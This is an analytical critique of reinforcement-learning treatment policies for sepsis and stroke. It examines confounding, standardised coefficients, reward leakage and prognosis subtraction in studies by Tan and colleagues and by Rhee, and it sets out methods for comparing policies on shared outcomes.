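Tan and colleagues describe the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent, and take this to confirm that the other results don't come from generic variation in treatment. That description fits mortality, where the coefficient is −0.01, but not shock resolution, where it is −4.17 hours. The shock coefficient is about four-fifths the size of the survival policy's and has the opposite sign, so patients who were further from random treatment recovered from shock sooner.

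The layout of the dose levels can probably explain this. The 25 treatments form a five-by-five grid, and a patient who receives neither drug sits in a corner. The average distance to a randomly chosen treatment is 3.17 from that corner, compared with 1.87 for a patient on the middle dose of both drugs. Patients who need no drugs are therefore the furthest from random treatment, and they also have short episodes of shock and many support-free days. Distance from the random policy thus separates mild patients from moderately ill ones, even though the policy does not depend on the patient's condition.

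Its near-zero coefficient for mortality also offers little reassurance, because patients on the highest doses, who often die, are as far from random treatment as patients given no dose.

### Amsterdam

The second dataset, AmsterdamUMCdb, comes from a Dutch university hospital and has 4,404 eligible patients, of whom 22% died. It lacks carbon dioxide, the Elixhauser index and two clotting measurements, so Tan and colleagues trained a second version of the reward on the MIMIC-IV patients using only the measurements that both databases contain. They applied that reward unchanged to the Amsterdam patients, but trained new policies there under all four rewards. The results therefore test whether the training method works in another hospital, but not whether the policies learned in Boston would work there.

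| Training reward | Mortality (log-odds) | Support-free days | Shock resolution (hours) | Fluid per step (ml) | Vasopressor per step (mcg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.54 (0.42, 0.65) | −0.59 (−0.68, −0.50) | 5.64 (4.34, 6.94) | 50.17 (36.26, 64.08) | 7.14 (4.35, 9.93) |
| SOFA-lactate | 0.60 (0.47, 0.72) | −0.47 (−0.56, −0.38) | 4.22 (2.93, 5.51) | 21.60 (7.39, 35.82) | 4.18 (1.43, 6.94) |
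| Survival | 0.58 (0.47, 0.70) | −0.52 (−0.61, −0.43) | 4.44 (3.13, 5.74) | 18.49 (5.76, 31.21) | 5.40 (2.63, 8.16) |
| NEWS2 | 0.31 (0.20, 0.43) | −0.34 (−0.43, −0.25) | 2.45 (1.12, 3.77) | 44.25 (29.47, 59.03) | 4.61 (1.64, 7.57) |
| None (random policy) | 0.24 (0.12, 0.37) | 0.04 (−0.06, 0.14) | −3.27 (−4.53, −2.02) | 2.42 (−12.90, 17.75) | 0.80 (−2.08, 3.68) |

The learned-reward policy again has the largest coefficient on every outcome except mortality. Its lead is less certain, because most of its interval for support-free days now overlaps the survival policy's. Overlap is a rough guide because both coefficients come from the same patients. Resampling those patients to get an interval for the difference between the coefficients would be more informative.

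Only the leading policy keeps its rank in Amsterdam, although Tan and colleagues say the order of the policies stays the same. The NEWS2 policy ranks second on shock resolution in Boston but last of the four trained policies in Amsterdam. The survival policy overtakes the SOFA-lactate policy on support-free days. The random policy's mortality coefficient rises from −0.01 in Boston to 0.24 in Amsterdam, close to the NEWS2 policy's 0.31. If the treatment of patients who died differed more from the recommendations of a policy that ignores the patient, some of the association for the trained policies may have nothing to do with good advice.

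The mortality coefficients in the two hospitals, 0.48 and 0.54, can't be compared directly. *Making apples from oranges* explains that adding a predictor of the outcome to a logistic regression model changes the odds ratio, even without confounding.

Suppose a factor multiplies the odds of death by 4 in two equally large groups, raising mortality from 5% to 17.4% in one and from 50% to 80% in the other. In the two groups combined, mortality rises from 27.5% to 48.7%, an odds ratio of only 2.5. The Amsterdam regressions leave out the Elixhauser index, so for the same reason their coefficients would differ from the Boston ones even if distance had the same effect in both places.

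### Outcomes inside the learned reward

Tan and colleagues argue that shared outcomes reduce reward circularity because the comparison doesn't rely on the learned reward. The formula doesn't include the learned reward, but the outcomes overlap with what went into the rewards. Mortality is part of all three standard rewards and is the only component of the survival reward.

The learned reward overlaps with more of the outcomes. Scores of 1 and 2 mean the patient died, and scores of 3 to 5 mean the patient survived. The summaries include the discharge destination. According to the printed instructions, the model may also receive the destination in a header, and going home generally reflects good recovery, but destination alone should not decide the score. The instructions also call for special attention to shock, ventilation and renal support, which the support-free days and the time to shock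 resolution measure.

The correlations between each reward's total over a stay and the patient's outcomes give an idea of how much of this information reached the learned reward. Its rank correlation with mortality is −0.57, and the survival reward's is −0.64. The second figure looks low for a reward that consists of survival, but a rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome has a ceiling. If a share $p$ of patients died, all of them had lower totals than every survivor, and no two totals were equal, the correlation would be

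$$-\sqrt{3p(1-p)}=-0.62\quad\text{for } p=0.153 .$$

Ties between patients with equally long records raise the limit slightly, which would account for the −0.64. The learned reward thus reaches about 90% of the limit. By the same arithmetic, a randomly chosen survivor would, about 96% of the time, have a higher total than a randomly chosen patient who died. The learned reward's correlation with discharge score is 0.59, compared with 0.40 or 0.41 for the three standard rewards.

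A reward that leads to more patients going home is useful, because patients want to go home, but this kind of leakage changes what the comparison can establish. The learned-reward policy has no lead on mortality, which all four rewards contain, but it leads on recovery, the outcome its reward contained the most information about. We would expect this pattern if the advantage came from having recovery outcomes in the reward, whether they came from a doctor's written text or a database column.

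Tan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the narratives. They point out that the NEWS2 reward gives feedback at every step too, so frequent feedback alone can't be the reason. But unlike the learned reward, NEWS2 includes no laboratory results or discharge information. A closer control would keep the preference method and replace the language model's scores with the 0-to-7 discharge score. If the resulting policy did as well, the narratives would have added little.

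### One standard deviation of what?

The paper describes standardising the distances and then fitting a model for each policy, so it presumably standardised each policy's distances separately. One unit then means a different dose gap for each policy. If $b$ is the change in outcome per dose level of distance, the reported coefficient is

$$\beta_1=s\,b ,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of that policy's distances. Suppose that each extra level of distance from either of two policies goes with 0.84 fewer support-free days. If the distances have a standard deviation of 1 level for one policy and 0.74 for the other, the reported coefficients are −0.84 and −0.62, the same as those of the learned-reward and survival policies.

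Statisticians have long warned that standardised coefficients may not be comparable. *Sampling and sensitivity analyses tools (SaSAT) for computational modelling* notes that there is no reason why one standard deviation of one variable should be comparable with one standard deviation of another. *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* reviews similar criticism, including criticism of the idea that standardised coefficients can always be compared across studies or subsamples.

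Different spreads can't explain the whole pattern, though, because changing $s$ multiplies all of a policy's coefficients by the same factor. The learned-reward policy's coefficients, divided by the survival policy's, are:

| Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Mortality | 0.96 |
| Support-free days | 1.35 |
| Vasopressor per step | 1.36 |
| Discharge score | 1.42 |
| Shock resolution | 1.52 |
| Fluid per step | 3.42 |

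If the learned-reward policy's distances had a spread 1.35 times as wide, the two policies would be equal on support-free days per dose level, but the learned-reward policy would be behind on mortality, at about 0.36 against 0.50. If its spread were only 0.8 times as wide, it would be ahead on every outcome, with 0.60 on mortality. So relative to mortality, recovery is more closely tied to distance from the learned-reward policy than to distance from the survival policy. But the claim that the two policies match on mortality depends on the spreads, which the regression tables don't include.

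Romero-Hernández and Camara used rank correlations for their two sedation policies to avoid assumptions about scale or linearity. Rank correlations have no units, but they still measure how closely distance follows the outcome, not how much a dose level matters.

Even a causal effect per dose level would not rank the policies, because the gain from following a policy also depends on how far doctors are from it. If each level of distance from policy E reduces support-free days by 0.5 and doctors are on average 2 levels away, following E would gain about one day per patient. If each level of distance from policy F reduces them by 0.8 but doctors are on average only half a level away, following F would gain 0.4 days, less than following E would, even though F has the steeper slope.

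### When the outcome contains the treatment

The largest difference between the policies is in treatment burden. Patients further from the learned-reward policy received much more fluid and vasopressor, and Tan and colleagues suggest from this that the policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment. But any low-dose policy would show the same pattern, regardless of how patients would do under it. For a policy of never giving a drug, the average distance is the treatment burden, measured in levels, while for a policy of always giving level 4, it is 4 minus the burden, which perfectly reverses the association.

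The coefficient for treatment burden mainly indicates whether a policy recommends less treatment than doctors give. Averaging the doses each policy recommends in the recorded states is an easier way to find this out. Tan and colleagues plot how often the clinicians and the learned-reward policy choose each treatment. The learned-reward policy favours minimal treatment in milder cases, and moderate fluids with selective use of vasopressors in more severe ones. The same plot for the other three trained policies would show directly which of them recommends the least treatment.

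Two of the recovery outcomes, support-free days and time to shock resolution, have the same difficulty because both count vasopressor use. A patient who spends two days on a vasopressor loses two support-free days by definition, and shock can't count as resolved while the drug is running. If a policy rarely advises vasopressors, patients who receive them have treatment that differs greatly from its advice, and they score badly on both outcomes even if the drug neither helped nor harmed them. An untreated patient with dangerously low blood pressure would also count as free of support. Time to shock resolution is less prone to this error, since low blood pressure counts as shock whether or not doctors treat it. Mortality and the discharge score don't include the treatment, and on those outcomes the learned-reward policy's advantage over the survival policy is absent or smaller than it is for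 fluids.

Severity is the other reason to expect low-dose policies to do well, as in the example of the drug with no effect. The regression adjusts for baseline severity, but its coefficients suggest that a patient's distance from a trained policy still reflects much of that severity. In the model for support-free days, the coefficient of the baseline shock index is −0.74 when the model includes distance from the random policy, −0.40 with distance from the survival policy, and −0.26 with distance from the learned-reward policy. The smaller coefficients mean that patients in worse shock at baseline tended to be further from the trained policies. Because distance tracks severity at baseline, it probably also tracks later deterioration, for which the model has no covariate, although one could argue that the pattern shows bad treatment harming the sickest patients.

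The learned reward may have picked up the same confounding before any policy was trained. Survivors in the records received fewer drugs, and the reward network takes the doses as inputs, so it can give a high dose a lower reward because high doses predict a poor outcome. Its totals correlate at −0.30 with the vasopressor dose, compared with −0.08 to −0.17 for the standard rewards, and in patients with a SOFA score below 5 it consistently penalises higher doses of both drugs. A policy trained on this reward would treat less, so its doses would differ more from those given to heavily treated patients, who were sicker. Each step is plausible, but the published results are not enough to determine how much of the advantage arises this way.

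A policy of never giving either drug would be easy to add to the regression because it needs no training. If its coefficients for support-free days and shock resolution were close to −0.84 and 7.79, low doses alone could explain the learned-reward policy's lead on recovery.

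## Stroke treatment and outcomes that mostly reflect severity

Tan and colleagues adjusted for severity when they compared patients, whereas Kihun Rhee, in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, subtracted it from the outcome before training and evaluating policies. Rhee studied drug treatment after ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. A learned policy at first seemed significantly better than the physicians, but the advantage almost disappeared after the subtraction. Rhee concludes that the apparent benefit in the original reward was actually severity. The results are consistent with that explanation but also with others, because both the reward and the policy differ between the two results.

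### Two decisions and a seven-grade outcome

The records come from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. A policy chooses a treatment twice, in the acute phase and at discharge, from six combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins. Antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants prevent clots in different ways, and statins lower cholesterol. At discharge, 59% of patients received two antiplatelet drugs and 2.5% received an anticoagulant alone.

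The policy's description of a patient has 421 items, and 98.3% of them barely change between the two steps, so this is close to a single-decision problem.

The main outcome is the modified Rankin scale three months after the stroke. As *Automatic prediction of stroke treatment outcomes* explains, 0 means no symptoms, 2 means slight disability in a person who still lives independently, 4 means being unable to walk without help, and 6 means death. Rhee's standard reward at the last step is

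$$r_T=-\frac{\text{grade}}{6}-0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{death}]+0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{grade}\le 1].$$

A smaller reward at the first step depends on how the patient's NIHSS score changes over 24 hours. NIHSS is a bedside measure of stroke severity, and higher scores are worse. The 24-hour score is missing for about 80% of patients, who get a reward of zero for that step.

Severity on arrival largely determines the Rankin grade. NIHSS, a measure of stroke severity, was the most common predictor in the models reviewed by *Prognostic models for complete recovery in ischemic stroke*, appearing in 17 of 23. Severity can also affect the two parts of the reward in opposite ways. In *Single vs. dual antiplatelet therapy before DOAC initiation in acute ischemic stroke*, a higher NIHSS score on arrival predicted a worse outcome at 90 days but a better chance of early improvement, since sicker patients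 have more room to improve.

### Gains that shrink

Rhee first used the larger registry to compare five families of algorithms on one common reward: conservative Q-learning, batch-constrained Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, imitation of the physicians, and a decision transformer, which predicts treatments from the sequence of earlier states, treatments and rewards. None showed an improvement over the physicians.

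Rhee's study has 14 reward designs but does not combine every design with every algorithm. The main reward comparisons all use conservative Q-learning with one setting. Each gain below is the policy's value minus the physicians', estimated by fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and averaged over 15 runs.

| Reward | Gain over physicians | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 | 0.048 |
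| Standard, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 | 0.0002 |
| Prognosis subtracted from the outcome | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 | 0.132 |
| Prognosis subtracted from both outcome and penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 | 0.001 |
| One-year outcome, prognosis subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 | 0.843 |

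The penalty subtracts 0.2 from the reward if NIHSS worsens by at least four points within 72 hours. The one-year analysis covers the 35,744 patients with a grade recorded at one year.

All these gains are small. One Rankin grade is worth 1/6, or 0.167, so a gain of 0.0025 equals 1.5% of a grade per patient. Rhee calls this clinically small because the usual threshold for an important change is one grade. Mishra, Sudheer and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Clinically Important Difference of Scales Reported in Stroke Trials*, traced that threshold to a survey of neurologists and found no study that had measured it properly.

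The threshold also applies to one patient rather than to an average. A gain of 0.0025 could mean that 1.5 patients in every 100 improve by a whole grade. *The Minimal Clinically Important Difference for Achievement of Substantial Reperfusion* (Lin and Saver, 2020) lists published thresholds of 1.3, 5 and 6.5 percentage points for trials that count patients with good outcomes. Even if all 1.5 patients reached a good outcome as a result, the gain would exceed only the lowest of these.

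### Why the learner's own predictions run high

Evaluating a policy takes less computation with direct Q-values, which are the returns the learning algorithm predicts for its chosen treatments. These predictions tend to be too high because the algorithm chooses the treatments with the highest predictions, including those it has overestimated by chance. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee's direct estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates.

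Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had already found direct estimates unreliable for ranking policies. They trained 96 policies on simulated sepsis patients, which let them calculate each policy's true value. The FQE ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking, compared with less than 0.3 for the learner's own predictions. However, the simulated patients had received treatments at random, which made accurate FQE estimates much easier to obtain than they are with hospital records.

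The upper end of the 5-to-131 range needs some caution because a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is near zero. For example, a direct estimate of 0.13 is 13 times an FQE estimate of 0.01 and 130 times one of 0.001. Rhee also suggests, while calling it speculative, that published gains of 0.10 to 0.32 might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 under FQE. But the three prominent papers Rhee criticises used weighted importance sampling or matching, according to the study's own table, so the ratio does not apply to them.

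### Subtracting the prognosis

Rhee calls it *reward-embedded confounding* when a reward carries information about how ill patients were to begin with, so that mild illness can look like good treatment in an evaluation.

Suppose half of all patients have mild strokes and end at grade 1 on average, while the other half have severe strokes and end at grade 4. A drug has no effect, but doctors give it to 80% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones. Patients who take the drug then average grade 1.6, and the others average 3.4. An evaluation that ignores severity would predict an average of 1.6 if everyone took the drug, but the true average would be 2.5. This error is a false gain of 0.15 on the reward scale.

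Something similar may have happened with statins in the registry. Statins were given to 92% of men under 65, whose strokes were relatively mild, compared with 87.5% of women 75 and over, whose strokes were the most severe on average. Statins were involved in 57% of the disagreements between the learned policy and the physicians.

To remove severity, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's three-month grade from 743 characteristics, leaving out the treatments. The model explained 70% of the variation in grades. The new final reward is

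$$r_T=-\frac{\text{grade}-\text{predicted grade}}{6}.$$

A patient with a predicted grade of 4 who ends at 3 now gets a reward of +0.17, and one with a predicted grade of 1 who ends at 2 gets −0.17. The standard reward would have been higher for the second patient. The correlation between the reward and NIHSS on arrival weakened from −0.52 to −0.05.

In the example, subtracting 1 from the mild patients' grades and 4 from the severe patients' grades makes the average zero with or without the drug, so the false gain disappears. But an evaluation that compared patients of the same severity would have shown no gain even without the subtraction.

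This holds generally. *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules* (Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues, 2015) proves that, for a single treatment decision, subtracting any function of patients' initial characteristics changes the value of every rule by the same amount. The same is true with two steps, as it was for reward shaping, so a policy's gain over the physicians should not change. The subtraction can still affect what an algorithm learns from a limited sample.

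If a fixed policy's gain does fall, either the evaluation had not adjusted properly for severity or the subtraction removed something besides initial prognosis. The adjustment could easily have been incomplete, since the prognosis model used 743 characteristics and the policy's description of a patient included only 421. In that case, FQE failed to remove ordinary confounding, and changing the reward only revealed it.

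Rhee draws a sharper distinction, partly on the basis of an E-value, which is the strength of association that an unmeasured factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The gain of +0.0101 has an E-value of 18.37, which seems very robust, yet the gain did not remain after the subtraction. Rhee calculated the E-value from the gain divided by its standard error, using a non-standard conversion, so it reflects the precision of the estimate more than its resistance to confounding. The same gain has an E-value of 18, 36 or 302 depending on whether the 15 runs count as 3, 5 or 15 independent results.

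A more direct test is whether adjustment makes differently treated patients comparable. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied such a test to sepsis data. They concluded that either the sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the test is too noisy for long sequences of treatments. The test should be less noisy for stroke, where two decisions with six options each give only 36 possible sequences.

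### How a share can exceed 100%

Rhee attributes 218.6% of the fall (from +0.0101 to +0.0025) to confounding in the final outcome. The figure comes from an experiment meant to adjust the outcome and the deterioration penalty separately.

| | Raw penalty | Prognosis subtracted from penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outcome | +0.0101 | not reported |
| Prognosis subtracted from outcome | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

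Adjusting the outcome lowers the gain by 0.0167, and then adjusting the penalty raises it by 0.0090. The net fall is 0.0076, so the share for the outcome is

$$\frac{0.01668}{0.00763}=218.6\%.$$

The share for the penalty is about −119%. The two changes have opposite signs, so these percentages are not shares in the usual sense. Adjusting the penalty first could give quite different percentages, but would require the missing cell.

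Rhee reports that adjusting the outcome has an average effect of −0.0101, but this figure fits a different comparison, between rewards with no penalty and rewards with the raw penalty. Adjusting the outcome lowers the gain by 0.0036 without the penalty and by 0.0167 with it, an average of 0.0101.

The interval around −0.0065 lies entirely below zero, so a policy trained to maximise this reward appears to earn less of it than the physicians do. The best policy for a reward can't do worse than the physicians on it, so either the algorithm failed to find a good policy or FQE misjudged the one it found. The 218.6% includes the effect of that error.

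### A changed policy and a changed yardstick

Rhee's appendices report results for each main policy only under the reward used to train it. The effective sample size is 0.21% of patients for the policy trained on the standard reward and 2.5% for the one trained after subtraction. These must be different policies, because a single policy would have the same percentage under both rewards.

The fall from +0.0069 to +0.0033 therefore reflects both a change in the policy and a change in the reward used to score it. Part of the change in reward is unrelated to prognosis, because the new reward also drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for grades 0 and 1. If a policy saved 1.5 in every 100 patients from death but left them at grade 5, its gain would be 0.0070 under the standard final reward and 0.0025 without those extra terms, even with no confounding.

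Chance could also explain the three-month fall. If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.0036 would have a standard error of about 0.0038. One p-value is just below 0.05 and the other is above it, but that does not make the difference significant.

The one-year results are stronger evidence for Rhee's explanation. The fall of 0.0137 is harder to attribute to chance, and neither version of the final reward has the extra terms. One version subtracts the average grade of all patients, and the other subtracts each patient's predicted grade. But the policies still differ, so two cells of the following grid are empty.

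| Policy trained on | Gain under the one-year reward | Gain after subtracting prognosis |
|---|---|---|
| One-year reward | +0.0133 | not reported |
| One-year reward minus prognosis | not reported | −0.0004 |

If the policy in the top row kept its gain of 0.0133 after the subtraction, the fall would have happened because retraining produced a worse policy. If its gain fell to zero, the problem would be in the original evaluation or the subtraction. Each column would also compare the two policies fairly, on the same reward.

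In theory, the two entries in each row should be equal, so any difference between them would measure evaluation error. A full grid for the five main three-month rewards would have 25 cells, and the study reports five of them. Filling in the other 20 would require more FQE runs but no new policies.

### What the subtraction may remove

Some of the lost gain may have been real, because the prognosis model learned from treated patients and its predictions include part of the benefit of treatment. Suppose a statin improves the outcome by 0.10 of a grade and 90% of similar patients take one. The predicted grade is 0.09 better than it would be without statins, so patients who take the drug do only 0.01 better than predicted, and those who don't do 0.09 worse. The full difference of 0.10 remains between similar patients, but part of it disappears when an evaluation compares groups with different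 rates of statin use.

Rhee estimates from the statin prescriptions that the subtraction could remove up to 27% of a real effect. Adding artificial treatment effects to the data gave a similar loss of 24–26%. Correcting the three-month gain of 0.0033 for a 27% loss raises it to about 0.0045. If the original gain of 0.0069 had been entirely real, about 0.0050 would remain after the subtraction, which is well within the interval around 0.0033.

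The loss could be greater if the prognosis model used information from after treatment. An appendix describes 749 characteristics as available at admission, but they included the discharge NIHSS score, discharge disability grade, length of stay and discharge destination, which Rhee removed when constructing the policy's description of a patient. For the prognosis model, the appendix mentions removing only six treatment indicators. If the discharge scores stayed in, the subtraction would remove any benefit of acute treatment that was already visible at discharge, and the 27% estimate doesn't allow for this.

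### A six-step checklist

Rhee turns the study's experience into a checklist for claims that a learned policy beats physicians:

1. Confirm the gain with FQE, and don't rely on direct Q-values that are at least twice as large.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of patients.
3. Calculate how strong unmeasured confounding would have to be to explain the gain.
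4. Subtract predicted prognosis from the reward and see whether the gain survives.
5. Look for the same effect with methods other than reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether the results are stable across subgroups.

None of the three prominent papers that Rhee reviewed, including Komorowski and colleagues' paper on the AI Clinician, reported FQE. Rhee acknowledges that the checklist comes from a single registry and needs testing elsewhere. Rhee does not follow the first step in the subgroup analysis, which uses direct Q-values to estimate that gains were 3.4 times as large in severe strokes. It would also help to evaluate the same policy before and after the subtraction in step 4.

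### Checks on fixed outcomes

For step 5, Rhee compared treatments on outcomes that do not depend on any training reward. The most relevant outcome is another ischaemic stroke, which the drugs studied are mainly meant to prevent. Among 32,583 patients, Rhee compared statins with no statins, two antiplatelet drugs with other treatment, and, in patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots), anticoagulants with no anticoagulants. The analysis combined weighting for the probability of treatment with a model of the outcome. The differences in recurrence were −0.3, +0.3 and +0.7 percentage points respectively, none statistically significant.

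Fixing the outcome makes these results easier to interpret than the policy gains, but it does not remove confounding. The same analysis found 0.5 points fewer deaths with two antiplatelet drugs and 1.0 point more recurrent strokes of any kind with anticoagulants, both statistically significant. Rhee says the antiplatelet result is consistent with the CHANCE and POINT clinical trials, but those found fewer recurrent strokes, not fewer deaths. Rhee attributes the anticoagulant result to sicker patients receiving the drug. That is plausible, but confounding could equally explain the antiplatelet result, and the analysis gives little reason to trust either result more than the other.

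The other check used a T-learner, which fits one outcome model to treated patients and another to untreated patients, then averages the difference between their predictions. The estimated benefit of statins was 0.0355 on the reward scale, or 0.21 of a Rankin grade. It fell by 75%, to 0.0088, after Rhee subtracted predicted prognosis.

The T-learner already adjusted for 719 of the 743 characteristics in the prognosis model, so the subtraction should have changed little if that adjustment had worked. Good adjustment is difficult here because only 4,403 patients had not received a statin, while 40,571 had. Another appendix reports a benefit of only 0.006 of a grade, apparently for the same patients and with the same method but without the subtraction. If that figure is correct, there was hardly any benefit for the subtraction to reduce.

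Both checks compare treatments, whereas the main analysis compares policies. A policy's outcomes also depend on which patients get each drug, so a policy could do well with a drug that has no average benefit, or badly with a useful one. The recurrence results therefore can't show how many strokes would follow under any of the learned policies. That would require estimating recurrence under each policy, using the same definition of recurrence and the same patients.

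## How to estimate the same outcomes for every policy

Comparing policies on a shared outcome $Y$, such as death or days on a ventilator, requires estimating $V_Y(\pi)$, the average outcome if doctors treated a given group of patients as policy $\pi$ advises. It is hard to keep everything except the reward equal and to find out whether the records contain enough information to compare the policies.

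### Before training

Before training any policy, researchers need to choose the outcomes, patients, time horizon and description of the patient's state that they will use for every policy.

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses only one reward, but its split of the data by date would suit a comparison of several. It studies when to give loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid, in 36,570 hospital admissions of patients who needed oxygen. It trains on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and tests on those from 2019. Unlike a random split, this also tests whether a policy still works after medical practice has had time to change.

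The time horizon includes both how long the policy controls treatment and how long the follow-up lasts. If a policy chooses doses for 72 hours and the outcome is death within 90 days, $V_Y(\pi)$ is the 90-day mortality under three days of the policy followed by 87 days of ordinary care. A policy that controlled treatment for a week would have more chances to help or harm, so all the policies need to control treatment for the same length of time.

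The policies must also use the same information and choose from the same set of treatments. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* expresses every policy, including those based on language models, as probabilities over one grid of 25 dose combinations. When the policies share a grid and use the same information, researchers can use one estimate of the clinicians' behaviour for all of them. If each policy had its own estimate, an apparent difference between two policies could come from differences between the estimates.

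### Training

Each reward should get the same algorithm, the same amount of tuning and the same number of random restarts. Identical settings are not always enough, because a reward with larger numbers can weaken the penalty that keeps a policy close to the clinicians. Romero-Hernández and Camara used an algorithm that largely avoids this. Their sedation policies maximise the average of

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\text{average of }|Q|},$$

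where $Q$ is the predicted return, $a$ is the recorded set of doses and $\alpha$ is a constant. Multiplying a reward by 10 makes $Q$ ten times as large and $\lambda$ a tenth as large, so the balance between the two terms stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward would still upset the balance, because it changes the average size of $Q$.

Tuning also requires a common rule for choosing the final policy. Lee and colleagues split their development data into training and validation sets in ten ways, chose the settings that did best across all ten, and retrained on all the development data. A researcher comparing rewards could do this for each reward, always choosing the settings with the lowest estimated mortality in the validation patients. Mortality would then have influenced every policy, so an outcome not used to choose the settings would be a more independent test.

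Averaging the outcomes over the restarts reduces the effect of chance and shows what a typical policy trained on that reward would do.

### One set of weights for every outcome

The weights in weighted importance sampling (WIS) don't depend on the outcome, so a researcher can calculate them once per policy and use them for deaths, support-free days and any other outcome in the records. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) needs a new model for each outcome.

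Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) make the same separation in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*. They write a reward as a weighted sum of features and summarise each policy by its average total of each feature. This summary is "decoupled from the reward function".

When every outcome is estimated with the same weights, errors in those weights affect all the estimates. If one survivor has most of a policy's weight, that patient can make the policy look good on mortality, support-free days and discharge destination at once. Agreement between the outcomes would then add little evidence that the policy is good.

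The outcomes should be undiscounted, because discounting would make a policy that merely postponed deaths appear to prevent some. The size of this effect would also depend on the step length. With a discount factor of 0.99, a death three days ahead would count as 0.83 of a death in four-hour steps but 0.49 in one-hour steps. Sun and Tang used a discount factor of 0.99 in training, where it can help the algorithm, and did not discount in evaluation. Their reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, so the undiscounted value is the percentage of patients who survive.

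### An example with four patients

Suppose the test set contains four patients, with the following weights under two policies unrelated to the earlier A and B.

| Patient | Died | Support-free days | Weight under A | Weight under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | No | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The estimated mortality rates are

$$\hat V_{\text{death}}(A)=\frac{2\cdot0+1\cdot1+1\cdot0+0\cdot1}{4}=25\%,\qquad \hat V_{\text{death}}(B)=\frac{0\cdot0+1\cdot1+1\cdot0+2\cdot1}{4}=75\%.$$

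The same weights give 3.25 support-free days under A and 1.75 under B. The effective sample size (ESS) is 16/6 = 2.67 for each policy.

These estimates don't show that A is better, although it looks far better on both outcomes. Patients 2 and 3 have the same weight under both policies, so the 50-point gap in mortality comes entirely from patients 1 and 4. If patient 4 had survived, both policies would have a mortality of 25%. If patient 4 had survived and patient 1 had died, A would have a mortality of 75% and B 25%.

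A researcher can get an interval for the difference in mortality by drawing patients at random with replacement many times and recalculating both policies' mortality from each draw. Using the same draw for both policies makes the comparison paired, so chance variation that affects both partly cancels out. For these four patients, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 100 percentage points.

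Even this is too optimistic, because no value in the interval favours B. Resampling can only repeat the patients in the table. The one whose treatment fits only A survived, and the one whose treatment fits only B died. A small ESS is therefore a reason to doubt both the estimate and its interval.

### Real intervals and reference policies

Lee and colleagues estimate that, among admissions in which their diuretic policy clearly diverged from the clinicians, mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a difference of 1.6 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.7). The policy stays unusually close to current practice, which helps keep the weights even. It sorts patients into 60 states, leaves the decision to doctors in 36, recommends the doctors' usual choice in 22, and diverges in only 2. However, an admission counts towards the mortality result only if the patient reached one of those 2 states, and earlier treatment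 may affect which patients do.

Comparing rewards requires an interval like this for the difference between each pair of policies, as well as between each policy and the clinicians.

The comparison should include the clinicians' own policy as a check. Lee and colleagues estimated mortality under this policy in the 2019 patients at 6.2%, the same as the actual rate. The check can fail only if the clinician model being evaluated differs from the one used to calculate the weights. If they are the same, every weight is 1 and the estimate automatically equals the observed mortality.

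A random policy and a policy of never giving the drugs are also worth including, because earlier sepsis studies found that faulty estimates could rank either one above the doctors. A policy based on guidelines, like the one Tan, Chen and colleagues used for tube feeding, is a more demanding comparison than random treatment.

Evaluating simple policies can also show how much the results depend on the estimator. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving intravenous (IV) treatment with never giving it, using sepsis records from MIMIC-III and a SOFA-based score where lower is better. One estimator gave 66.29 for always treating and 67.15 for never treating, with widely overlapping intervals. The other, which allows for treatments missing from the records, gave 62.10 (60.16 to 64.04) and 68.63 (67.03 to 70.22), clearly favoring always treating. A narrow interval from one estimator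 therefore doesn't include the uncertainty about which estimator to trust.

*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimates for every policy, from a simulated model of patients, fitted Q evaluation (FQE), weighted importance sampling, and a weighted doubly robust method. Agreement among them is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent estimates, because the doubly robust method combines importance weights with the FQE predictions, and all four rely on the same confounded records. The study also mixes a uniformly random choice of treatment, with 5% weight, into its model of how clinicians choose treatments. With 25 possible treatments, this would keep every estimated probability at 0.2% or more, so no single step could multiply a patient's weight by more than 500.

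### Policies with different time steps

Sun and Tang faced a similar problem to researchers comparing rewards when they compared policies that make a decision every 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours. Evaluating each policy only on records divided into its own time steps would have tested the policies on different versions of the data. They therefore took 18,377 intensive-care stays that were usable at all four step sizes, scaled the fluid levels to the length of the step, and tested the policies for each step size on all four versions of the records.

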